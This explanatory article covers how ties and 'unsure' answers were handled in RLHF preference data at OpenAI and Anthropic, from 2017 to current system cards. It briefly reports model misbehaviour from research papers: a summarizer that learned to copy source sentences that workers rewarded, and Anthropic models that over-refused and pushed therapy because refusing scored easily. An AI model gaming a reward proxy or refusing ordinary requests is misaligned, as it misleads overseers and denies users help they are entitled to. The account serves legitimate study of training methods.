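# What annotators could answer when companies collected human preference data, and what happened to their non-choices

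## What can an annotator answer when comparing two AI responses?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt and two or more responses that a model has written to it, then reports which response is better. A comparison is one such judgment between two responses. The people who do this work are usually paid contractors. Papers call them labelers, crowdworkers or raters, and here "annotator" means any of them.

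Annotators mostly give their verdict by clicking on one of the answers that a labeling interface offers, rather than in their own words. This set of answers is the response format. The narrowest format is a forced choice, in which the annotator must name one response as better. Wider formats let annotators declare a tie, say they are unsure, reject both responses or skip the task. Any answer that does not name a better response is a non-choice. Non-choices are a problem for the people who collect them because the usual training method has no way to use them.

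### From comparisons to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with a model already trained to imitate human-written answers. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. A ranking contains one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

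Next, OpenAI trained a reward model on those comparisons. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting words. Training pushes it to give a higher number to the response annotators preferred.

In the third step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model it started as. Annotators don't judge these answers as they are produced. The scores come from the reward model, so they already reflect how researchers handled ties and doubtful cases when preparing the comparisons.

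The scores become predictions through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works out scores from the results of paired contests. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. The paper compared it to the Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

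To train the reward model, researchers need a number that is large when its prediction was bad. The standard choice is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores both responses equally, 0.31 when the annotator's choice is 1 point ahead, and 0.13 when it is 2 points ahead. If the choice is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order. The loss shrinks as the choice's lead grows but never reaches zero, so training on a pair with a recorded winner always pushes the two scores a little further apart, unless other comparisons have the opposite effect.

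The formula needs a chosen response and a rejected response, and an annotator who clicks "about the same" provides neither. Researchers have to decide how to handle that click before training, and the annotator usually never learns what they decided. They can delete the pair, pick a winner anyway, or replace the winner and loser with a soft label, a target between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie. Christiano and colleagues used soft labels for video clips that people found equally good, and left out clips that people could not compare. Some statisticians have instead changed the formula to give ties their own probability.

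The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so two excellent responses one point apart produce the same loss as two dangerous responses one point apart. An annotator therefore cannot report that both responses are bad, either by picking a winner or by giving a soft label of 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues noted that adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, and they had to set the zero point separately by shifting the scores until human-written answers averaged 0.

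### The answers on offer

A user might write that her father has a few weeks to live and believes the house he built is still in the family, but that she sold it two years ago to pay her debts. She asks whether she should tell him. Response A candidly says that he has a right to know, and suggests how to begin. Response B gently says that the confession would mostly relieve her, and suggests ways to spend the time that remains. Both are well written and free of factual errors.

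| Response format | What the annotator can answer | What happens with the dying-parent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A is better, or B is better | Someone sure that candor is right and someone who leans that way by a hair both click A. Someone who does not want to rank the two must click something. |
| Graded scale without a midpoint | A or B is better, by a little or by a lot | A torn annotator can retreat to "slightly better" but still has to pick a side. |
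| Scale with a midpoint | The same, plus "about the same" | The midpoint takes in both the annotator who sees no difference in quality and the one who sees a large difference in kind. |
| "Unsure" | No verdict reached | This suits an annotator who would want to know how lucid the father is. |
| "Neither is valid" | Both responses fail | This suits an annotator who thinks that any advice is reckless until the assistant has asked more questions. |
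| "Incomparable" | The two cannot be ranked against each other | This suits an annotator who finds no common measure for honesty and comfort. |
| Skip | Nothing; the annotator passes over the task | An annotator who buried a parent last month moves on. The reason may go unrecorded. |
| Flag | A label for why the task should not be judged, or for a fault in a response | The annotator marks the prompt as sensitive, or marks B as harmful advice. |
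| Free text | A written comment | "A is more honest and B is kinder. It depends on the father." |

Real interfaces combine several of these. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, let annotators record the strength of their preference by calling one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could also answer "neither response is valid", but only if both responses were "so bad that there is no point in identifying a winner" and each had a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2. If both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, the annotator had to choose. That would apply to the dying-parent pair, so an annotator who could not rank candor against gentleness would still have had to choose a response.

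The same project asked annotators for a written justification of 10 to 50 words, which its guidelines said had to begin with a verdict. The first sentence had to say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other or, if neither was valid, that one was as unhelpful as the other.

Other recent projects are more permissive. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle and could add notes. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) offered both "Tie" and "Both Fail", which separates two equally good responses from two equally useless ones. Its annotators were evaluating finished models, where a non-choice causes little trouble because it can be counted alongside the other answers. The same is true of Arena, a public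 website where visitors vote between the answers of two models and can call a tie.

Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators a Skip button and told them to use it when the task was very unclear. Annotators also answered yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. An annotator who marked a response as harmful still had to rank it against the others.

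The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the interface for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science", because hardly anyone has studied how small changes to it affect what people do. The book reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked the textbook's author to pick between two responses with nearly the same content.

### Five things a non-choice can mean

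That ChatGPT screen shows the simplest reason for not choosing, which is that the responses don't differ in any way a person should care about, so any winner would be arbitrary. This is the only case in which a target of 0.5 matches exactly what the annotator thinks.

An annotator may also be unable to tell which response is better. One may well be better, but both are long, the difference is subtle, and the annotator hasn't found it after several minutes. More time or a second annotator might help. Lack of knowledge is a separate problem, because more time won't help an annotator without medical training compare two answers about drug doses. The remedy is to send the pair to a nurse or a pharmacist. In the example of the father and the house, someone who works in palliative care might know enough about late confessions to choose when another annotator couldn't.

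Both responses may be unacceptable. The annotator can tell what is wrong with them, and may see which is worse, but does not want either to count as a success. The reward model would ideally learn to give both a low score, but training on this pair alone with the standard loss cannot achieve that.

Last, the annotator may decline to rank the responses. The annotator has read both, understands the subject, finds no defect in either, and sees that they differ greatly. For example, one may tell a dying man the truth while the other spares him from it. The annotator may believe that neither ranks above the other, or that someone paid by the task is the wrong person to decide. More time or expertise would not change that. If an assistant is to favor one kind of response in such cases, someone at the company has to decide that and say so.

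A single "about the same" or "unsure" button combines several of these, though whoever runs the project should handle the five differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the first from the last. It uses ideas from legal theory to sort pairs of responses by what a list of principles recommends. Under consensus, at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. Under indifference, no principle favors either. Under conflict, at least two principles favor different responses. The paper's example resembles the dying-parent pair. A tired user who has trouble concentrating asks for health advice, and the best response depends on whether the annotator prioritizes accuracy, referral to a doctor or easing anxiety.

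Conflicts between principles were fairly common. The researchers had GPT-4o check pairs of responses from two public safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's, against 21 principles. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs. The figure depends on which principles were listed and how GPT-4o interpreted them, and an annotator might still rank the responses when principles conflict.

Buyl and colleagues use a narrower notation for annotators than for principles. An annotator's answer is 1 if they prefer one response, −1 if they prefer the other, and 0 if they prefer neither. The 0 stands for indifference, but its formal definition also fits a person who refuses to rank the responses. Buyl and colleagues add that human preference datasets seldom allow a 0, since it seems to convey nothing useful about the two responses. That holds only if every non-choice has the first of the five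 meanings, and arguably not even then, because a judgment that two responses are equally good is information about both.

### When the format has no room for doubt

Annotators can still be unsure when the interface has no button for saying so. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues from sixty years of survey research that people who have no opinion usually give an answer when asked for one. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They have also found that the distribution of answers shifts sharply when "I don't know" is an option, which suggests that some of the answers given without that option were really non-choices.

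Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them, from preferences that people form on the spot. An annotator who picks the candid response on Monday and the gentle one on Thursday may be weighing real considerations each time, but giving the most weight to a different one. Averaging such answers over many occasions still shows which way the person leans, which isn't true of non-attitudes. In a forced-choice dataset, both kinds of answer look like firm preferences.

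It is uncertain how much this problem affects comparisons. In experiments on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. But those annotators were rating harm on a scale, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier, especially when one is clearly better. The problem is concentrated in questions of value, such as the one raised by the dying-parent pair.

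In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Ten people are too few to rely on, but the result fits the suspicion that people with no firm preference choose "slightly better", which is the closest they can get to a tie on a scale without a midpoint.

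### What companies disclose today

For the newest commercial assistants, the public documents on training data give almost no information about which options annotators had. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model, a long report on testing and safety that includes a short passage on training. In the 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its data sources, and it repeats the phrase in the 2026 card for GPT-5.6. The phrase covers comparisons, along with nearly anything else a person might type. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is even shorter. It describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, and it no longer mentions human trainers.

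European law requires a further document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It is a standard form with questions about web crawlers, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. Under "other sources", OpenAI states that it and its vendors create data to improve the model, and gives the example of experienced professionals who produced samples of office work. The form has no question about how people judged responses, and OpenAI does not describe this in its answers.

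Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, states that workers on outside platforms help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same words. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the section on training. The phrase "preference selection" confirms that people still choose between responses. The rest of the passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions. It does not specify whether workers can call a tie or, if they can, what Anthropic does with that answer.

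OpenAI disclosed more in 2022, when the InstructGPT paper included screenshots of the labeling interface and long excerpts from the instructions. To find out what happened to ties and skipped tasks, readers have to rely on research papers like this one and on open datasets. Several of these sources are years older than the assistants now in use.

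## What did OpenAI do with ties and doubtful answers, from 2017 to InstructGPT?

OpenAI changed its treatment of ties from one project to the next. In 2017 its researchers split a tie evenly between the two sides. In 2019 they offered no tie option. In 2020 they let annotators express indifference but did not explain what happened to those answers in training. In 2021 they split ties again, and in 2022 they encouraged annotators to declare ties and then deleted them. These changes are unlikely to come from ignorance of earlier practice, because the teams overlapped. Paul Christiano and Jeff Wu each co-wrote four of the five papers on this work. None of the papers compares one treatment of ties with another, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from what annotators were looking at and what the researchers wanted from them.

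### "Tie" and "can't tell"

In the earliest project, Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up arrow for "tie", and the down arrow for "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each judged several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task.

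The researchers stored each answer as the two clips plus a pair of weights, w_1 and w_2, that add up to 1. A choice of the first clip gave weights of 1 and 0, and a tie gave 0.5 and 0.5. The loss for the pair was

loss = −w_1 log P(1 preferred to 2) − w_2 log P(2 preferred to 1).

Weights of 1 and 0 give the standard loss, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss that is lowest when the reward model gives both clips the same total score. "Can't tell" answers were not recorded.

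Christiano and colleagues call the discarded pairs incomparable, but their instructions told contractors to press "can't tell" if they did not understand what was happening in a clip or found it hard to evaluate, so the answer recorded confusion. A contractor who understood both clips and still thought that neither ranked above the other had no key for saying so, although this can't have come up often with one-second clips of a walking robot.

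In one task the robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The instructions warned contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen. A tie therefore often meant two failures, even though the paper describes the answer as "equally good".

The instructions also supplied tiebreakers for other pairs that might have ended in a tie. For a hopping robot, contractors were to choose the clip with more movement to the right or, if the two were roughly equal, the clip in which the robot was higher. If an Atari clip began after the player had died, they could treat it as average play. OpenAI could write such rules because it knew exactly what it wanted the robot to do. It is much harder to write a rule for choosing between a candid and a gentle answer, as in the example of the woman who sold her father's house.

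The Atari contractors, unlike those who judged robots, were also told to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. In Q*bert, a game about changing the color of blocks, the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and difficult to evaluate. They did not report how often contractors pressed each key, so readers cannot know whether the confusion led to discarded pairs, ties or guesses.

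"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) allows for mistakes that contractors never reported. It assumes a 10 percent chance that a person answers any given pair at random. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the contractor prefers a clip, the adjusted probability is 0.9p + 0.05. This stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken click adds at most −log 0.05, about 3.0, to the loss. Under the standard formula, the loss from the same click keeps growing with the reward gap. The loss functions that OpenAI published for its later work on summaries and InstructGPT do not include this allowance.

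The paper comments on the value of ties only in a footnote about a simulated judge. For some experiments, the researchers replaced the contractors with a program that compared the true rewards of the two clips. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often earned nothing, and the program recorded a tie. According to the footnote, such ties never made up a large majority of the data, and they gave the reward model significant information as long as they were not too common.

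That is weak support for collecting ties from people. The program's ties were between clips that had earned exactly the same reward, while a contractor's tie meant that two clips looked about the same after a few seconds. The footnote also gives no figures for how many ties there were or how many would have been too many.

### Picking the best of four

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Workers for the labeling company Scale AI read a prompt and four texts the model had written, then picked the best. Offering four texts made better use of the time a worker spent reading the prompt.

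OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt with four texts, and Scale sent back a number from 0 to 3 for the text the worker chose as best. The choice was forced, because no number stood for a tie or a refusal. The instructions reprinted in the paper mention neither. OpenAI therefore could not tell from this data when a worker had found no single best text.

The reward model learned from these picks through a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for four options:

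P(b is best) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3)).

Four equally good texts should each have a 0.25 probability of being chosen, but the record of each task shows only the winner and doesn't show how the other three compare with each other.

Pairs of workers chose the same text 38 percent of the time for cheerful continuations and 46 percent for Reddit summaries, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had picked at random. Pairs of the paper's authors agreed 62 and 61 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that many of these tasks have no clear right answer, especially when the texts are similar. Some of the disagreement probably came from people who saw little difference between the texts but had to pick one.

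The researchers came away wary of asking workers to pick the best of four summaries. A summary can be accurate but badly written, or well written but incomplete, so when all four are flawed, a worker has to decide which flaw matters most. Honest people, including the researchers, found it hard to do this consistently, which made careless workers harder to spot. The researchers thought that collecting more answers and averaging them would not remove all of the practical difficulties. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, because two people who disagree about the worst problem can still agree that each has found a real one.

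OpenAI had already tried ratings from 1 to 10 and abandoned them. Ratings could cluster around 7 and 8, which let a lazy worker pass the quality checks by giving those numbers, and workers' standards drifted as the model changed. The checks used test questions on which several trusted workers had agreed, so how a worker handled doubtful cases hardly affected that worker's record.

One accident shows what can go wrong when annotators cannot reject every option. OpenAI instructed workers who were choosing cheerful continuations never to pick sexually explicit text, however positive it was. Then a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever workers liked least, while the same bug kept the text fluent. The model soon produced only sexually explicit continuations, even for innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only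 after it had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that workers should have had something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets anyone on a production line stop it. A "none of these" answer would have given a weaker warning, but only if someone had been awake to read it.

The summarization model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. The researchers hadn't wanted it to copy so much, but workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. The researchers suspected that some workers were mainly checking whether a summary had been copied, since that is quick to check and a fairly good sign that the summary is accurate. Each worker's answer was recorded as a number from 0 to 3, which didn't show whether the worker had read closely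 or skimmed.

### Nine points of confidence

In the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues again trained models to summarize Reddit posts. To get better data from people, this time they paid annotators by the hour and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Annotators saw two summaries at a time and first noted what each seemed to mean without the original post. They then rated, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

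The middle of such a scale can mean either "equally good" or "no idea which is better", and the paper uses two words for what appears to be the same answer. The researchers exclude comparisons where someone expressed "indifference" from their agreement calculations, and those marked "uncertain" from a table about edited summaries.

The paper includes a pair of summaries that might have called for a third answer besides A or B. In the original post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is about to shop for a wedding dress. She is afraid that she will cry about not having a mother there and offend her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentions both the dress and her trouble with the bridal party, but describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote. Summary B is accurate but misses the post's general point. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

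The researchers picked this example to show a conflict between accuracy and coverage. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with "essence" first and accuracy third. The instructions also said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality off against another.

Leaving out the indifferent answers affects the paper's best-known figures on data quality. Annotators agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, but both figures cover only comparisons where each person preferred one option. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs, one of them is indifferent about 20, and they agree on 62 of the other 80. Agreement is 78 percent if the 20 are left out, 72 percent if each counts as half an agreement, and 62 percent if they count as disagreements.

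Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 percent on the easiest, and reached about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion could therefore resolve much of their disagreement, either because someone had missed something or because someone gave way.

Stiennon and colleagues used the confidence scale mainly to decide which answers to trust. People use such scales differently, so they set a separate threshold for each annotator, above which they expected the annotator's answers to match the researchers' 80 percent of the time on average. They removed everything below that threshold from the validation set, the held-out comparisons they used to choose the best of several reward models, so a model's performance on close calls did not affect the choice.

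The researchers also tried filtering the training data in the same way, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence answers helped less than high-confidence ones, but keeping them was still better than omitting them. Dropping the annotators who agreed with the researchers least often did not help either.

Information theory makes this result plausible. An answer that is right 80 percent of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information, and one that is right 60 percent of the time carries about 0.03. Roughly ten of the weaker answers provide as much information as one of the stronger, but they are still worth having if someone has already paid for them.

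The paper gives no figures for this result, which concerns only annotators who leaned one way, however slightly. The result doesn't show whether an answer in the exact middle of the scale would also have helped.

The researchers do not explain what they did with those middle answers in training. They used the standard loss, so every pair needed a winner and a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. OpenAI's published data include the confidence ratings, so other researchers can use them. Each record also has a field for the choice, and the sample record in the documentation has a choice of 1 and a confidence of 8. It isn't clear from this example whether the choice field holds an arbitrary winner when the annotator was indifferent.

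### Half a win for each answer

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quotations from the pages it found. Annotators compared two answers and chose one of five final verdicts: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" or "B much better". In training the reward model, the researchers gave ties a soft label of 50 percent, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They merged "much better" with "better", so the reward model learned nothing from the strength of a preference.

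The final verdict had no "can't tell" option, but the researchers tried to design the task so that annotators would seldom need one. It is much easier to check whether a quoted source supports an unfamiliar claim than to know whether the claim is true, so annotators did no research of their own. They marked how well the references supported each claim, compared the answers on several narrower points, and then gave the overall verdict. The instructions also ranked the criteria, starting with whether an answer contained unsupported information.

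A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so an annotator who called two answers equally good after working through the sources had probably reached a judgment about them. Someone who pressed the up arrow after watching two short clips may not have.

Nakano and colleagues also counted ties in their statistics. If one person called a pair equal and another chose a side, they scored it as half an agreement. By this measure, annotators agreed with researchers 74 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent. The summarization project's figures are similar but leave out indifferent answers, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

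The WebGPT paper also counts a tie as half a win when it evaluates the finished model. The model's answers scored 56 percent against those of human demonstrators who had used the same web browser. That score doesn't show how often annotators saw no overall difference between two answers. It could come from 56 wins and 44 losses in every 100 comparisons, or from 40 wins, 32 ties and 28 losses. In the second case, the model wins 59 percent of the comparisons that have a winner.

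OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, so outsiders can at least count the ties in the training data, or train a reward model with and without them. Each answer has a score between −1 and 1. The two scores in a pair always add up to zero, and in a tie both are 0.

### Ties encouraged, then dropped

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues replaced pairs with rankings of four to nine responses, and annotators could give several responses the same rank. Ties "are encouraged" when responses seem to be of similar quality, according to the caption of an interface screenshot. But "ties were dropped" afterward, according to the appendix on training the reward model.

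Suppose an annotator ranks five responses, with A first, E last, and B, C and D tied in between. Five responses make 10 pairs, and dropping the tied pairs (B–C, B–D and C–D) leaves 7 for training. Each tied response still appears in two of them, losing to A and beating E. These pairs train the reward model to score B, C and D between A and E, but not to score them equally.

Ties can remove more comparisons from larger rankings. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and an annotator who sorts them into three tied groups of three removes 9 of those pairs. An annotator who gives every response the same rank removes all 36. The prompt then contributes no comparisons, just as if the annotator had pressed the Skip button, even though this annotator read and ranked every response.

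Encouraging ties and then deleting them lets annotators keep arbitrary comparisons out of the data. Someone who has to put nine responses in strict order will invent an order for the ones in the middle, and every invented position adds several such comparisons.

The filter also removes sincere judgments that two responses are equally good, which Nakano and colleagues had kept as soft labels months earlier. Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators' weakly held answers still improved the reward model, so some of the pairs that annotators tied for InstructGPT might have produced useful data if the annotators had needed to choose. Ouyang and colleagues don't discuss keeping ties as soft labels or requiring a choice.

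OpenAI also did not publish the share of ties. The paper reports about 33,000 training prompts for the reward model. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, that is roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the deletion, but the paper does not report how many remained. OpenAI did not release the rankings, so outsiders cannot count the ties, though they can for WebGPT. The paper reports that annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and compares this with 73 percent among researchers in the summarization project. The 73 percent figure excludes indifferent answers, but the paper does not explain how its own calculation treats ties.

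### When two responses are harmful in different ways

One passage in InstructGPT's instructions covers a harder kind of tie, in which both responses could do harm. For example, one response to a question about a noisy neighbor might include an ethnic insult, and the other might invent a legal right that gets the user into trouble. Annotators were supposed to give the lower rank to the response more likely to harm the people affected, or "mark these outputs as tied" if the task did not make clear which one that was.

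This passage comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, when annotators were judging finished models. Those judgments did not train the reward model, so we can't combine the passage with the sentence about dropped ties to conclude that OpenAI collected ties between unlike harms and then threw them away.

Annotators' priorities also changed between the two stages, from helpfulness to the user during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the evaluation priorities as what they really cared about. If a user asked for something dangerous, annotators could therefore rank a response that complied above one that refused during training, and do the reverse in the evaluation. The researchers explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

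The tie instruction assumes that one of the responses would do more harm, and that the annotator may be unable to tell which. OpenAI had met the same difficulty earlier in the project, when it asked annotators whether each response was "potentially harmful". It dropped that question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

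An annotator might also know what each response would do and still refuse to rank an insult against a falsehood. That annotator could mark the same tie, and the ranking would not show the difference. OpenAI researchers have since experimented with collecting reasons alongside rankings. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out why a crowd preferred one response to another, so in *CoVal* they paired contested prompts with written criteria that readers can inspect.

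## Which comparisons did Anthropic leave out of its helpful and harmless data?

Anthropic left out every comparison in which the annotator had clicked the weakest preference on the scale, keeping only those with a preference "stronger than the weakest available" (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the same year, OpenAI removed pairs from the InstructGPT data that its annotators had declared tied. Anthropic's annotators had no tie button, so they had to favor one response even when they had only a slight preference.

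### The small A and the small B

Annotators chatted with a model by text. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, annotators asked for help with any task that could be done in writing and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had described a similar two-response interface the year before.

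Annotators answered on a row of buttons running from A to B. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the scale had eight points, and the even number ruled out a tie. The filtering rule would then remove the two middle positions, 4 and 5. Bai and colleagues gave every remaining comparison the same weight regardless of preference strength, so position 3 counted as a full win for A, just as position 1 did.

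The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told annotators to click one of the middle buttons, the small A or the small B, if two responses were "equally helpful or unhelpful", and especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic told them that this would help "avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". Those buttons appear to have marked the weakest level of preference. If so, the explanation makes sense, because pairs at that level were deleted and neither response would be rewarded.

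The small letters therefore covered pairs of equally good responses and pairs of equally bad ones. Annotators who couldn't tell which response was better, or didn't want to rank them, probably clicked there too, since no other option on the scale fit. Once Anthropic deleted these comparisons, nobody could count how many were of each kind.

The paper's account of data collection gives the sizes of the datasets but not the number of comparisons removed. If annotators had used all eight positions equally often, the rule would have removed a quarter of Anthropic's comparisons. The true share could be much smaller or larger.

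A weak click still determined which response the conversation continued from. Suppose an annotator plays the woman who sold her father's house, can't decide between the candid response and the gentle one, and clicks the small B for the gentle one. The next comparison is between two follow-ups to the gentle response. If she clearly prefers one, that comparison enters the dataset with the gentle response in its prompt and no sign that she was undecided about it.

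Late in the project, Anthropic also let annotators hired through the freelancing site Upwork edit one of the responses when both were poor. It then stored a comparison between the edited text and the original, assuming the edit was better, instead of the annotator's judgment of the two original responses. This affected less than 10 percent of the data from the last stage of collection.

### Whose sense of "helpful"?

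Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data from many conversations would be worth as much as a smaller dataset checked more carefully. Anthropic did tell annotators that lying isn't helpful, give them examples of good and bad responses, and discuss difficult cases with a core group on Slack. Annotators still often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work.

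When Anthropic vetted its workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, about 20 of them had produced some 80 percent of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not screen anyone for agreement with other annotators.

Anthropic later measured how often its researchers and annotators chose the same response. They agreed on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did worse on it than on the full test set.

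Those 320 comparisons had already passed the filter. In every one, the annotator had reported more than the weakest preference, so comparisons that annotators marked as close can't explain the low agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the topics. The researchers noticed that annotators who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, and that choosing became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated.

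### Choosing the worse response

In the harmlessness task, annotators picked the more harmful response, so Anthropic labeled that response as rejected for training and the other as chosen. Anthropic had them pick this way so they could see how far a model's bad behavior would go. It had earlier asked them to provoke harm while picking the least harmful response, but some found this confusing and made mistakes.

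A response could therefore win just because the other was worse. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined about 4,200 of the winning responses in the published harmlessness data. They judged 43.7 percent harmful, for example because the model answered a dangerous request or insulted a minority group. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model wrote nonsense or misunderstood the question. Only 11.8 percent were desirable, such as refusals on safety grounds or explanations of the danger.

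The researchers did this classification themselves and read each conversation only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the pattern shows that the filter could miss comparisons between two harmful responses. If one response was terrible and the other slightly less so, a red-teamer could have a strong and sincere view about which was more harmful, and the comparison then stayed in with a harmful response as the winner. The instructions for the helpfulness task advised annotators to click the small letters when both responses had serious problems, but a red-teamer had little reason to follow this advice, since serious problems were the goal.

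Bai and colleagues saw a related problem in their own models, some versions of which recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought refusing was an easy way to get a high harmlessness score, and that the data contained few examples of anything better. Because annotators kept steering toward the worse response, later turns seldom showed how a model might explain what was wrong with a request or talk the user out of it. The researchers recommended that others have annotators choose the better response instead.

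### Calibration on the pairs that remained

Anthropic collected the data in three stages. The table shows the number of comparisons from each stage and how often the final reward model scored the annotator's choice higher on held-out pairs.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
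| Best of several responses, usually 16, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The falling accuracy suggests that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. Annotators may therefore have clicked the small letters more often in the later stages. If so, the filter removed a growing share of comparisons as the models improved, but the published figures can't confirm this.

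Bai and colleagues also used held-out comparisons from the first two stages to test whether their reward models were calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often annotators chose each response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very close to perfectly calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers concluded that, within the range they tested, they could trust the scores to reflect the probability that people would prefer a response.

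The held-out comparisons came from the same filtered data, so the result describes only pairs on which annotators had a fairly definite view. The paper does not mention this limit. Suppose annotators judge 125 pairs with a reward gap of 1. They have a definite preference in 100 of them, and the higher-scored response wins 73, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the other 25 they click the small letters, about half for each side. The reward model is perfectly calibrated on the first 100 pairs, but over all 125 the higher-scored response wins only about 68 percent of the time.

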